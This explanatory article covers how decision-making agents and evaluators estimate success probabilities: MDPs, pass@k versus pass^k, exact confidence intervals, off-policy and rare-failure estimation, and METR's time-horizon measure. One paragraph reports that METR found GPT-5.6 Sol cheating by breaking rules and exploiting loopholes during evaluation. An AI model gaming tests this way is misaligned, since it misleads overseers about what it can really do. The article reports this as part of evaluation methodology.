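# How a Sequential Decision-Making System Can Estimate What It Can and Cannot Do When Outcomes Are Partly Random

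## What it means for an agent to know what it can do

Capability assessment means working out which outcomes a system can bring about, under what conditions, and how often. A pocket calculator's capabilities can be given as a list of functions, but a household robot, a delivery vehicle or a software agent built on a language model acts in many steps whose results depend partly on chance, and a command that worked this morning may fail this afternoon. Its capabilities are best described as a set of probabilities that depend on conditions. When the system estimates these probabilities itself, researchers call it self-assessment.

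In most of this literature, an agent is the system that picks the actions, together with the models and algorithms it uses to pick them. An agent "knows" what it can do if it stores or can compute an estimate of its chances, and the estimate agrees reasonably well with what happens when it tries. Statisticians call this agreement calibration. The word "knows" is figurative here and does not imply awareness.

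*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical reason for wanting such estimates. People quickly infer what another person can do from a single performance, and this habit misleads them about machines, which succeed and fail differently from people. A user who has seen a robot clear one table can easily overestimate how much they know about its abilities.

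### States, actions and chance

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of sequential decision-making with partly random outcomes. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, transition probabilities, and rewards, which are numbers expressing how desirable each step is. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on what came before. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Planning algorithms look for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight. The process has stochastic dynamics if the same action in the same state can lead to different next states.

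*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) uses a café robot as its running example. The robot can pick up an item, put one down, and move between the counter and the tables. Its "pick item" command can work only when the arm is empty, the battery has charge, and the robot and the item are in the same place. Under those conditions, the robot ends up holding the item with probability 0.7. With probability 0.2, the battery goes flat and the item stays where it was, and with probability 0.1, nothing changes.

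One try therefore succeeds 70% of the time. After "nothing changed", which happens 10% of the time, the robot is back in its starting state, so a sensible policy would try again. If p is the chance of eventual success from that state, then p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. A flat battery ends the task, so p is well below 1. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first retry, which raises the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.77.

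If moving and putting down always work, the robot's chance of clearing three items in a row is 0.78³, or about 0.47. Most people would say that this robot can pick things up, but it fails to clear a table of three items slightly more often than it succeeds.

The rewards can also hide a capability. Suppose the designers score a successful pick-up at +1 and a flat battery at −4. The expected score of a try is then 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, and it stays negative even if the robot can retry, so the best policy is to leave the can on the table. An observer would never see the robot pick anything up, although it would succeed seven times in ten if made to try. Because the probability of success depends on the policy, an assessor has to say whether the agent was following its own policy or one the assessor imposed. Verma and colleagues impose a policy by including one in each test task for the agent to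 carry out.

### "Can" and "reliably does"

Suppose the robot tries to pick up the can five times, with a 0.7 chance of success each time. A staff member recharges the battery and puts the can back between attempts, so the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.3⁵, which is above 0.99, and the chance of five successes is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. After five tries, the robot will almost certainly seem able to pick up the can, but it will quite likely seem unable to do so reliably.

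In general, if each try succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and all of them succeed with probability p^k. Researchers who test language-model agents call the first quantity pass@k and the second pass^k. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the first climbs towards 1 as k grows and the second sinks towards 0. More tries push the two claims further apart. (Independence matters here. Without the member of staff and the charger, no number of retries takes the café robot past 0.78.)

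In current systems, the gap between succeeding at a task once and succeeding every time is large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 507 tasks in simulated business workflows and ran each task twenty times. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model compared, but its estimated rate of succeeding on all twenty runs was 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated rate of succeeding on all twenty, at 47.53%. The older GPT-5.2 failed every run on 77 tasks and succeeded on every run on 44. On the other 386, it succeeded on some runs and failed on others, so "can it do this?" has no yes-or-no answer for those tasks.

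Averages over many tasks hide much of this. In the same test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of single attempts (ranking fifth) and on all twenty attempts for 46.89% of tasks (ranking second). If it had a 58% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded twenty times in a row on only about two tasks in 100,000. The tasks must therefore differ greatly, with the model succeeding almost every time on nearly half of them and only sometimes or almost never on most of the others. A user learns little from the 58% about how the model will do on a particular task.

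*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a constructed example to show that two different problems can produce the same pass rate. A model attempts ten tasks four times each and at first solves nine of them every time. After its performance declines, it might still solve six tasks on every attempt but never solve the other four, or it might still solve nine tasks on some attempts but no task on all four attempts. Both patterns are compatible with 24 successes in 40 attempts. In the first case, the model has lost abilities, and its user should stop giving it the four tasks it no longer solves. Checking and retrying may be enough in the second case, where the model has become less consistent.

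Researchers have not settled on a meaning for "capability." *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, roughly equates capability with at least one success in three tries and reliability with three in three. Scores fall two- to threefold from the first measure to the second. But an agent can succeed once by luck. One that guesses blindly among four options will be right at least once in twenty tries 99.7% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) excludes lucky guesses by counting a task as feasible for a model only if the chance of success exceeds a fixed margin above zero. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses "capability" to mean the average success rate over runs. A claim that an agent "is capable of" a task is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries behind it.

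A high k-try score is also weak evidence of what an agent could learn. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets the gap between one-try and k-try success as a sign of solutions that the current policy can produce, but not consistently. That gap may be a reason to train the agent further, but the k-try score neither predicts nor bounds the success rate after training.

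Consistency is not good in itself, since an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent's repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome. It separately examines whether the agent takes similar paths and spends similar amounts of time and money. An agent can be consistent in its outcomes but not in its paths or spending, which makes its actions harder to audit and its costs harder to predict.

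### What a capability statement has to fix

The same robot can have a success rate of 17%, 47%, 78% or 99% depending on how someone puts the question, so the question needs to be reported with the rate. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, define a robot's proficiency by the probability and extent of its success, within a time bound, across a set of variations in the environment, and relative to standards that suit the setting. The test tasks of Verma and colleagues are more exact, since each one fixes a starting state, a policy, a stopping condition, a maximum number of steps and a number of attempts. Combining these requirements and adding side effects gives six items.

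| Part | For the café robot | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The robot holds the soda can | "Holds it" and "has delivered it to the dishwasher" have different chances |
| Starting conditions | Arm empty, battery charged, robot and can at the same table | With a flat battery the chance is 0 |
| Time limit | At most two pick-up commands in a run | 0.70 with one command, 0.77 with two, 0.78 with no limit |
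| Number of tries | Five separate runs, with a recharge between them | At least one success: above 0.99. Five successes: 0.17 |
| Side effects that count as failure | A knocked-over glass | If one successful pick-up in ten knocks over a glass, 0.70 becomes 0.63 |
| Standard | Success in at least 75% of runs | The robot passes with one retry and fails without it |

The time limit and the number of tries are easy to confuse. The time limit caps what the agent may do within one run, where an early mishap such as a flat battery affects everything that follows. The number of tries is how many fresh runs the assessor allows, and the assessor also decides whether one success is enough. Verma and colleagues' procedure uses "can" in its weakest sense, recording that a policy can reach its goal if the agent gets there at least once in the allotted attempts. Their method estimates the probabilities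 separately.

Statements of what an agent can do most easily omit side effects, because designers usually have success in mind. Israelsen and colleagues separate what an agent achieves from how it achieves it, and argue that an assessment needs both. In their example, a truck delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The possible outcomes they list include not only the delivery time and the number of interceptions, but also damaged doughnuts and courtesy towards other road users.

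### Agent, context, evaluator and standard

To clarify what a capability belongs to, the same paper defines the agent as the algorithms, models and data needed for a task, along with any approximations those algorithms rely on. Hardware, such as the motor, gripper and battery, is part of the context instead. The context also includes the starting state, the surroundings, and every other variable that affects the result but doesn't appear in the agent's own description of the world. For the truck, such a variable could be the temperature of its processor or the state of the traffic.

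This is a slightly odd place to draw the line, because in ordinary speech the café robot includes its arm. A useful consequence, though, is that a capability is a property of an agent in a context, never of the agent alone. For example, a worn gripper can lower the chance of a pick-up from 0.7 to 0.4 without any change in the agent. Some changes of context are harmless. A truck that can deliver doughnuts can presumably also deliver bread or medical supplies. But a new demand to save fuel or avoid potholes may greatly reduce what the agent can do if the designers never planned for it.

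Israelsen and colleagues divide the influences on an agent's performance into those its designers considered and those they did not. They point out that a sophisticated agent rests on too many assumptions to check one by one. A broken assumption may change the odds of success without causing failure. For example, the truck could benefit if the gang's motorcycles break down.

The evaluator judges the agent and can be a user, an engineer, a separate monitoring program, or the agent itself. The evaluator applies a standard, which is a threshold such as a minimum rate of successful deliveries or a maximum delivery time. Two evaluators can reach opposite conclusions from the same figures without either being wrong. For example, a success rate of 0.78 may be high enough for a café owner who wants help with the cans but too low for one who wants help with the hot soup.

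### Randomness in the world and ignorance about the agent

An estimate of 0.7 can be uncertain for two unrelated reasons, because each try is random or because some fact about the robot is unknown. The café robot has a fixed 0.7 chance of success on each pick-up. Another robot comes from a factory where 70% of the units always work and 30% have a dead gripper, and the buyer cannot tell which kind has arrived. Before the first try, 0.7 is the right estimate for both. If each robot then picks up a can, the estimate for the factory robot rises to 1, since a unit with a dead gripper could not have done it. The estimate for the café robot stays at 0.7 and would still be 0.7 after a thousand tries.

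The uncertainty about the first robot comes from the world, while the uncertainty about the second comes from the buyer's ignorance. Most real cases mix the two, and a standard identity separates them. If p is the unknown chance of success, the variance of the next result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, is the expected value of p(1 − p), which measures randomness, plus the variance of p, which measures ignorance. Suppose a tester starts by treating every value of p as equally likely and then sees 7 successes in 10 tries. The randomness term is about 0.21, and the tester's estimate of p has a standard deviation of 0.13. After 700 successes in 1,000 tries, that standard deviation has dropped to about 0.014, but the randomness term is still about 0.21. The tester now knows the odds very well but can predict the next pick-up no better than before.

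An estimated 70% chance of success doesn't show how uncertain the estimate itself is. Norton and colleagues allow for this when they describe the simplest form of self-assessment as a probability, perhaps with information about its uncertainty. Israelsen and colleagues use the term second-order uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about uncertainties. The distinction between ignorance and randomness matters in practice because more tests can reduce ignorance but not randomness. When failures are due to randomness, improving the chance of success requires a better robot, a recharge between tries, or a lower standard for success.

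Data reduce ignorance only about the context they come from, so a thousand pick-ups in a bright café do not establish what would happen in a dim one. The border between randomness and ignorance also depends on how finely one describes the world. The café robot's user sees true-or-false facts such as "the battery has charge", while the underlying state includes exact angles and positions. Some of the 0.2 chance of a flat battery may come from cells that were already low, a detail missing from the user's description. An assessor who measured the voltage could predict some of what had looked like chance.

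### Who assesses, and when

An outsider can assess an agent without seeing inside it. Verma and colleagues' method needs only the names of the agent's commands and the ability to have the agent carry out sequences of them, in a simulator if real trials would be dangerous. However, each answer requires running the agent. The agent itself, or a module built into it, can often produce an estimate with fewer runs because it already has a model of the task and the results of its own planning. But a mistake in that model harms both the plan and the estimate. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own approach, since the data behind a self-assessment come largely from the agent's own version of the task and may be untrustworthy from the start.

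The idea of building such estimates into machines goes back at least to 2015, when Hutchins and colleagues coined the term "machine self-confidence", according to Israelsen and colleagues. The designers wrote the values in by hand for each situation, and the machine displayed them to its user. A 2017 survey of such assurances, *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right*, describes a later proposal by Aitken in which the machine rates its ability to carry out a task, given the gaps in its knowledge of the world, of itself and of its own reasoning. The rating could run from −1 (no confidence) to 1 (full confidence), with 0 for total uncertainty. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) splits self-confidence into five factors and computes ratings from information the agent already has from setting up and solving the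 task, so no expert has to foresee every situation.

Self-confidence in this sense differs from the probability of success. A robot that nearly always finishes in 59 seconds, against a limit of 60, is very likely to succeed, but a slightly heavier can might make it miss the limit. Israelsen and colleagues want the rating to reflect how much margin the robot has, as well as the quality of the models and methods behind the prediction.

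The timing of an assessment is separate from who makes it. Norton and colleagues distinguish assessment before a task, which predicts how it will go, from assessment during the task, which lets the agent adapt, and assessment afterwards, which informs later behaviour. Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, want one robot to do all three. The chance of success can change considerably during a single task. For the café robot with three items to collect, it starts at 0.47, rises to 0.60 once the first item is safely down and to 0.78 after the second, but drops to zero if the battery goes flat. A pick-up attempt that changes nothing leaves the chance of success the same, provided the robot may keep trying.

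Those shifts occur while the model remains correct, but the surroundings can also change in ways the model never covered. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a search-and-rescue robot whose initially sound estimate becomes outdated when debris falls into its path. A supervisor who still relies on that estimate is then judging the robot by conditions that no longer hold.

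## Estimating the chance of success from repeated runs

The most direct way to find out how often an agent succeeds is to run it many times and count the successes. The simplest version has five steps.

1. Fix the policy, including its software version and settings, and write down the outcome, time limit and side effects that define success.
2. Describe the context that the estimate should cover, and draw the starting conditions of each run from it at random.
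3. Choose the number of runs, n, before the first one.
4. Run the agent, reset the world between runs, and count the successes, k.
5. Report k, n, the rate k/n and an interval around that rate.

The second step determines what the rate measures. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a robot policy's performance as its average score over environments drawn from the distribution the evaluator cares about.

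### The exact interval

Suppose a café robot with an improved gripper puts away the can in 45 of 50 runs. The observed rate is 0.90, but a robot with a true chance of 0.85 or 0.93 could easily have produced the same count. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of exactly i successes in n runs is C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs succeed. The statisticians Clopper and Pearson built an interval directly from this formula. Its lower limit is the value of p at which 45 or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value at which 45 or fewer would have that probability.

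These two values are quantiles of the beta distribution, so any spreadsheet can compute them even though they have no general closed form. The lower limit is BETA.INV(0.025, k, n − k + 1) and the upper limit is BETA.INV(0.975, k + 1, n − k). For 45 successes in 50 runs, the 95% interval goes from 0.782 to 0.967. A café owner who requires a 75% success rate can accept this robot, because the whole interval is above 75%, but an owner who requires 80% can't yet rule out that it falls short.

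The 95% means that if many evaluators followed this procedure with many robots, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true chance of success. The exact method's intervals often contain it more than 95% of the time, so they are somewhat wider than necessary. Many robotics papers use the Wilson interval instead, which gives 0.786 to 0.957 here but can contain the true chance slightly less than 95% of the time. The textbook formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.817 to 0.983. It performs worst of the three when the chance of success is near 0 or 1, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns. After 50 successes in 50 runs, its interval has zero width, which would imply that the robot could never fail.

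### What a clean record proves

A robot that has never failed in testing may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the q for which this chance equals 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 100 clean runs, that is 2.95%. (An evaluator who wants a two-sided interval replaces 0.05 by 0.025 and gets 3.6%. *Physical AI* uses the two-sided version when it gives 83.2% as the lower limit on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials.)

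Solving the formula for n shows that it takes at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) runs without a failure to establish, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below q. For small q this is close to 3/q, so a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many runs.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
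| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Requiring this many runs without a failure makes it unlikely that a bad robot will pass, but it also rejects many good ones. A robot that fails in 0.5% of runs has half the failure rate that the 1% limit allows, yet it gets through 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. An evaluator who wants to pass such robots reliably needs to plan more runs and allow a few failures.

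### New starting conditions or repeats

The binomial formula requires independent runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson interval to the failure rates of policies it treats as black boxes, and makes episodes independent by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for each one. Independence is harder to achieve with real robots. *Physical AI* points out that trials can be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. For example, if someone knocks the camera out of position, every later run is affected.

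The interval is still valid when starting conditions differ in difficulty, as long as the evaluator draws them at random for each run. It will be too narrow if the evaluator repeats a few conditions and counts every repeat as independent evidence. Suppose the robot always succeeds on a third of the café's table layouts, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest, so its overall rate is 0.5. Trying 60 random layouts once each gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.065. Trying 10 random layouts six times each also takes 60 runs, but the standard error is 0.134, which makes the estimate only as precise as one from about 14 independent runs. The error is larger because most of the variation is between layouts, and repeating the same layouts doesn't reduce it.

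Measuring consistency on a given task still requires repeated runs. To measure both consistency and the overall success rate, an evaluator can run many layouts a few times each and compute the interval by treating each layout, not each run, as one sample.

An average may also hide a condition in which the agent does badly. The 45 successes in 50 runs could be 40 out of 40 in daylight and 5 out of 10 in the evening. A café that opens only in the evening needs the evening success rate, but the exact interval from those ten runs is 0.19 to 0.81, so it needs many more evening runs. However, picking out the worst condition after the test exaggerates the problem. If the robot's chance of success is 0.9 in each of ten conditions and the evaluator runs it ten times in each, there is a 52% chance that it will succeed seven times or fewer in at least one condition. The evaluator should choose the conditions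 that matter before the test, or test the worst one again with fresh runs.

### Stopping early

Robot time is expensive, so an evaluator who sees good results after 20 runs may want to stop there. But a confidence interval designed for a fixed number of runs isn't valid when the results determine when to stop. Suppose a robot fails in 3% of runs. The chance that it completes 100 runs without a failure is 4.8%, so a clean record is decent evidence against a failure rate that high. But if the evaluator restarts the count after each failure, perhaps after an adjustment that made no difference, the chance of getting 100 clean runs at some point rises to 39% with ten starts and 100% with no limit on the number of starts.

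Peeking has the same effect when the evaluator compares two policies. Someone who applies an ordinary 5% significance test at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, will find a difference between two equally good policies about 19% of the time, because each test is another opportunity for a significant result to occur by chance. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks robot policies, identifies this as the mechanism behind many common forms of p-hacking, the practice of analysing data until a significant result appears.

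Sequential tests allow early stopping by accounting in advance for repeated checks of the results. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), the evaluator chooses the acceptable false-positive rate and the maximum number of trials before starting. After each pair of trials, the evaluator uses a precomputed rule to decide whether to continue, declare a difference, or stop without declaring one. The rule minimises the expected number of trials while keeping false positives below the chosen rate. *AnyRank* builds on anytime-valid methods, whose guarantees hold no matter when the evaluator stops. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to scores that are more informative than success or failure, such as partial completion of a task.

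Sequential testing modestly reduces the number of trials needed. *Physical AI* cites a sequential test that needs up to 32% fewer trials than competing tests with equal correctness and power. A comparison with a fixed number of trials needs about 356 per policy to distinguish a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7, with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cutting that number by a third would still leave far more trials than most laboratories run.

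### What robot studies report

Recent robot evaluations that do report confidence intervals show how wide those intervals are at practical sample sizes. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a language model designs the decision problem on which a robot policy is then trained, and each task gets ten independent trials. Ten successes out of ten give a Wilson interval of 0.72 to 1.00, and seven out of ten give 0.40 to 0.89. Each trial generates and trains a new policy, so the rates describe the method that makes policies rather than any single policy.

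*Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) ran each of four methods 30 times per task on a real robot, resetting the scene by hand and varying where the objects lay. On a gear-assembly task, the new method succeeded 25 times (interval 66.4% to 92.7%) and the best rival 11 times (21.9% to 54.5%), so the intervals don't overlap. On a second task, removing the lid of a Petri dish, the counts were 20 and 10, and the intervals overlap slightly (48.8% to 80.8% and 19.2% to 51.2%). An ordinary test of the difference between 20 and 10 successes out of 30 still gives a p-value of about 0.01, which is evidence that the methods differ. Each interval describes the uncertainty in one method's success rate, so comparing two methods requires an interval or test for the difference.

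*DreamAvoid* (2026) ran 40 real-world trials of each method on each of four tasks. It compared the methods within each task before combining the results, so that differences in task difficulty could not obscure differences between methods. Its pooled intervals apply only to those four tasks. *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning* (2026) used 300 rollouts per condition with varied object placements, enough to bring the half-width of the interval below six percentage points.

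Testing two policies on the same scenarios can also reduce the number of runs needed. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) is about how little a team of robots can communicate without losing performance. The evaluators run a candidate policy and a full-communication reference on the same scenarios, then count those where only the candidate succeeded and those where only the reference did. Scenarios where both succeed or both fail cancel out when the evaluators calculate the difference in success rates, candidate minus reference. The candidate counts as sufficient if the lower bound on this difference is at least minus five percentage points, and the evaluators use fresh scenarios for this final decision.

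Such care is not yet the norm. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, notes that RoboArena, a test programme with thousands of rollouts at seven institutions, reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. The review also cites an example from a guide to good practice in which two policies are evaluated 20 times each and their success rates differ by 18 points, yet the chance that the apparently worse policy is the better one still exceeds one in ten. The review recommends about 100 real rollouts to estimate a single success rate, which guarantees a confidence interval with a half-width of roughly ten points. Reducing the half-width to five points takes about 400 rollouts.

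### Using the logs of another policy

Off-policy estimation uses runs recorded under an old policy b to estimate how often a new policy π would succeed. It weights each run by the probability that π would produce it divided by the probability that b would. The transition probabilities of the world appear in both and cancel, so the evaluator does not need to know them. The weight is therefore the product of π(a | s)/b(a | s) over the run's steps, where π(a | s) and b(a | s) are the probabilities that each policy chooses action a in state s. The estimated success rate of π is the sum of the weights of the successful runs divided by the total number of runs.

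This gives the right answer on average, but only under conditions that are easy to violate. The old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, and the log must contain the old policy's action probabilities and whatever information it used. If a staff member steered the robot away from wet floors without recording it, the weights will be wrong.

Long runs cause a more basic problem. Suppose the café robot chooses 50 times in a run whether to approach from the left or the right. The old policy went left with probability 5/6 each time, and the new policy always goes left. Each left approach multiplies the run's weight by a ratio of 1.2, and a single right approach reduces the weight to zero. On average, only about one logged run in 9,100 goes left all 50 times, and that run gets a weight of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. With 5,000 logged runs, there is a 58% chance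 that none goes left every time, which makes the estimate 0. If exactly one does and it was a success, the estimated success rate is 9,100/5,000, or 182%.

The decline is slower when the policies are closer. If the old policy went left half the time and the new one goes left 60% of the time, each ratio is 1.2 or 0.8. After 50 choices, 1,000 logged runs are roughly as informative as 140 runs of the new policy, and after 200 choices they are less informative than a single run.

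Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, and capping the largest weights makes it steadier, but both introduce some bias. The evaluator can also fill gaps in the data with a model of the world, but that model's errors then affect the estimate. When the task is long and the policy is appreciably different, a few dozen fresh runs may be more informative than a large archive.

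### Failures too rare to wait for

If the robot spills hot soup on a customer once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator would need about a million ordinary runs to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. Importance sampling applies the same weighting idea to the world's disturbances instead of the agent's choices. It usually requires a simulator in which the evaluator can set the probabilities of those disturbances.

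Suppose the spill happens only when the floor is slippery and a customer steps back at the wrong moment, two independent events with a probability of 0.01 each. The evaluator simulates each with probability 0.5. A quarter of the runs then end in a spill, and each spill gets the weight (0.01/0.5)², or 0.0004. The estimate is 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001, the correct rate. About 300 of these runs give the same precision as a million runs at the original probabilities.

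The gain depends on correctly guessing what causes the failure. If soup also spills when the battery sags on a turn, and the altered simulation doesn't make that more common, 300 runs will almost certainly miss it. The estimated chance of failure will then be too low, and its interval will be too narrow to reveal the error. Adaptive versions of the method use early runs to learn which disturbances bring the agent closer to failure, then sample those more often, but they can settle on one route to failure and overlook another.

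Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for failures without directly estimating their frequency. It turns the test into a second sequential decision problem in which a search algorithm chooses the disturbances at each step. The algorithm receives a reward when the agent fails and a penalty for each improbable disturbance, so it looks for the most likely path to a failure. Finding that the robot spills the soup when the floor is wet and a customer is impatient is more useful than finding that it spills the soup in an earthquake. The search produces a list of plausible failures for the designers to fix. If it finds none, the result gives no numerical bound on the failure rate, because the runs were not random draws from the intended context.

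### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses repeated runs to express the capability of language-model agents in units of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work unattended. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a two-hour task.

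The current version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, such measurements were missing or unusable and an expert's figure stands in. The agent then makes six independent runs at each task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

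ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

Here P is the chance of success on a task of length t. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, and β is how much it falls each time the task length doubles. The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, since the system tends to succeed or fail on them together.

At P = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At P = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). For a steep curve with β = 2, that factor would be about 1.6. Real curves are much flatter. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a factor of nearly 11. That gives a β of about 0.4, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only a third.

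The curve is flat partly because the time a task takes humans only roughly predicts how hard it is for an agent. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, much like the café robot with its table layouts. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on each task of that length.

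In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus objects that a 50% threshold does not address reliable performance at all. The fitted curve supports his objection more than the headline numbers do. Extended to 99%, the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 would give a horizon of about seven seconds, though this figure is unreliable because the curve's shape so far from the middle is a guess. METR declines to publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would be highly sensitive to a few broken ones. It expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, but has not measured this.

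Even the middle of the curve is open to dispute. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in log₂ t with a flexible curve shared by all models and predicted held-out results better. In their fit, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human times. Treating them as uncertain widens the horizons' intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant.

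The intervals have grown as the agents have improved. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and it now warns that its tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The reason is the same as for a robot with a clean record. The journalist Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if it has tasks that the model fails. Few of the tasks are very long, and the completion times for those are more often guesses.

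The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended more on the definition of success than on the number of runs. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR normally scores a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. R&D World reported that this rule gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting the cheating runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that excluding them removed data from some of the most informative tasks. METR regards none of the three values as a robust measurement.

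*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the tasks that depend on judgment, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

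Success rates on real work are also lower than the horizons would suggest. OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In March the figures were 23% and 13%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's measure greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. But the two sets of figures come from different contexts. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored by a program, while OpenAI's staff choose what to delegate and, the company warns, may delegate different work as the models improve. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

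## Predicting outcomes from the agent's own model

Real runs are slow, and an agent can't make them before its first attempt at a new task. An agent that plans with a model of the world can instead simulate its policy in that model and count how often each outcome occurs. The procedure has five steps.

1. Start from the state of the world that the agent currently observes.
2. Find the action that the policy picks in that state.
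3. Draw the next state at random, using the model's transition probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the task ends or the time runs out, and record the outcome.
5. Repeat the whole run many times. The share of runs with each outcome estimates its probability.

Suppose the café robot's model contains the correct odds for a pick-up, and the robot keeps trying until it succeeds or the battery goes flat. Out of 10,000 simulated attempts to clear three items, about 4,700 would clear all three, 1,340 would clear two, 1,730 one and 2,220 none. These shares estimate the outcome distribution. The standard error of the first share is half a percentage point and would shrink with more runs, but it only measures how closely the simulation matches the model. If a worn gripper later lowers the real chance of a pick-up, the simulation will overestimate the chance of clearing all three items, however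 many runs it uses.

### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

A prediction of this kind can fail because the model is wrong, the agent planned badly, or it misunderstood what the user wanted. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework that Israelsen and colleagues developed mainly at the University of Colorado Boulder, rates each of these problems separately. Each of its five factors compares a statistic of the agent's decision-making with a standard that the evaluator sets.

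| Factor | What it asks | Example for a delivery truck |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Does the policy lead to acceptable outcomes? | Falls if the truck must first make a stop far from its destination |
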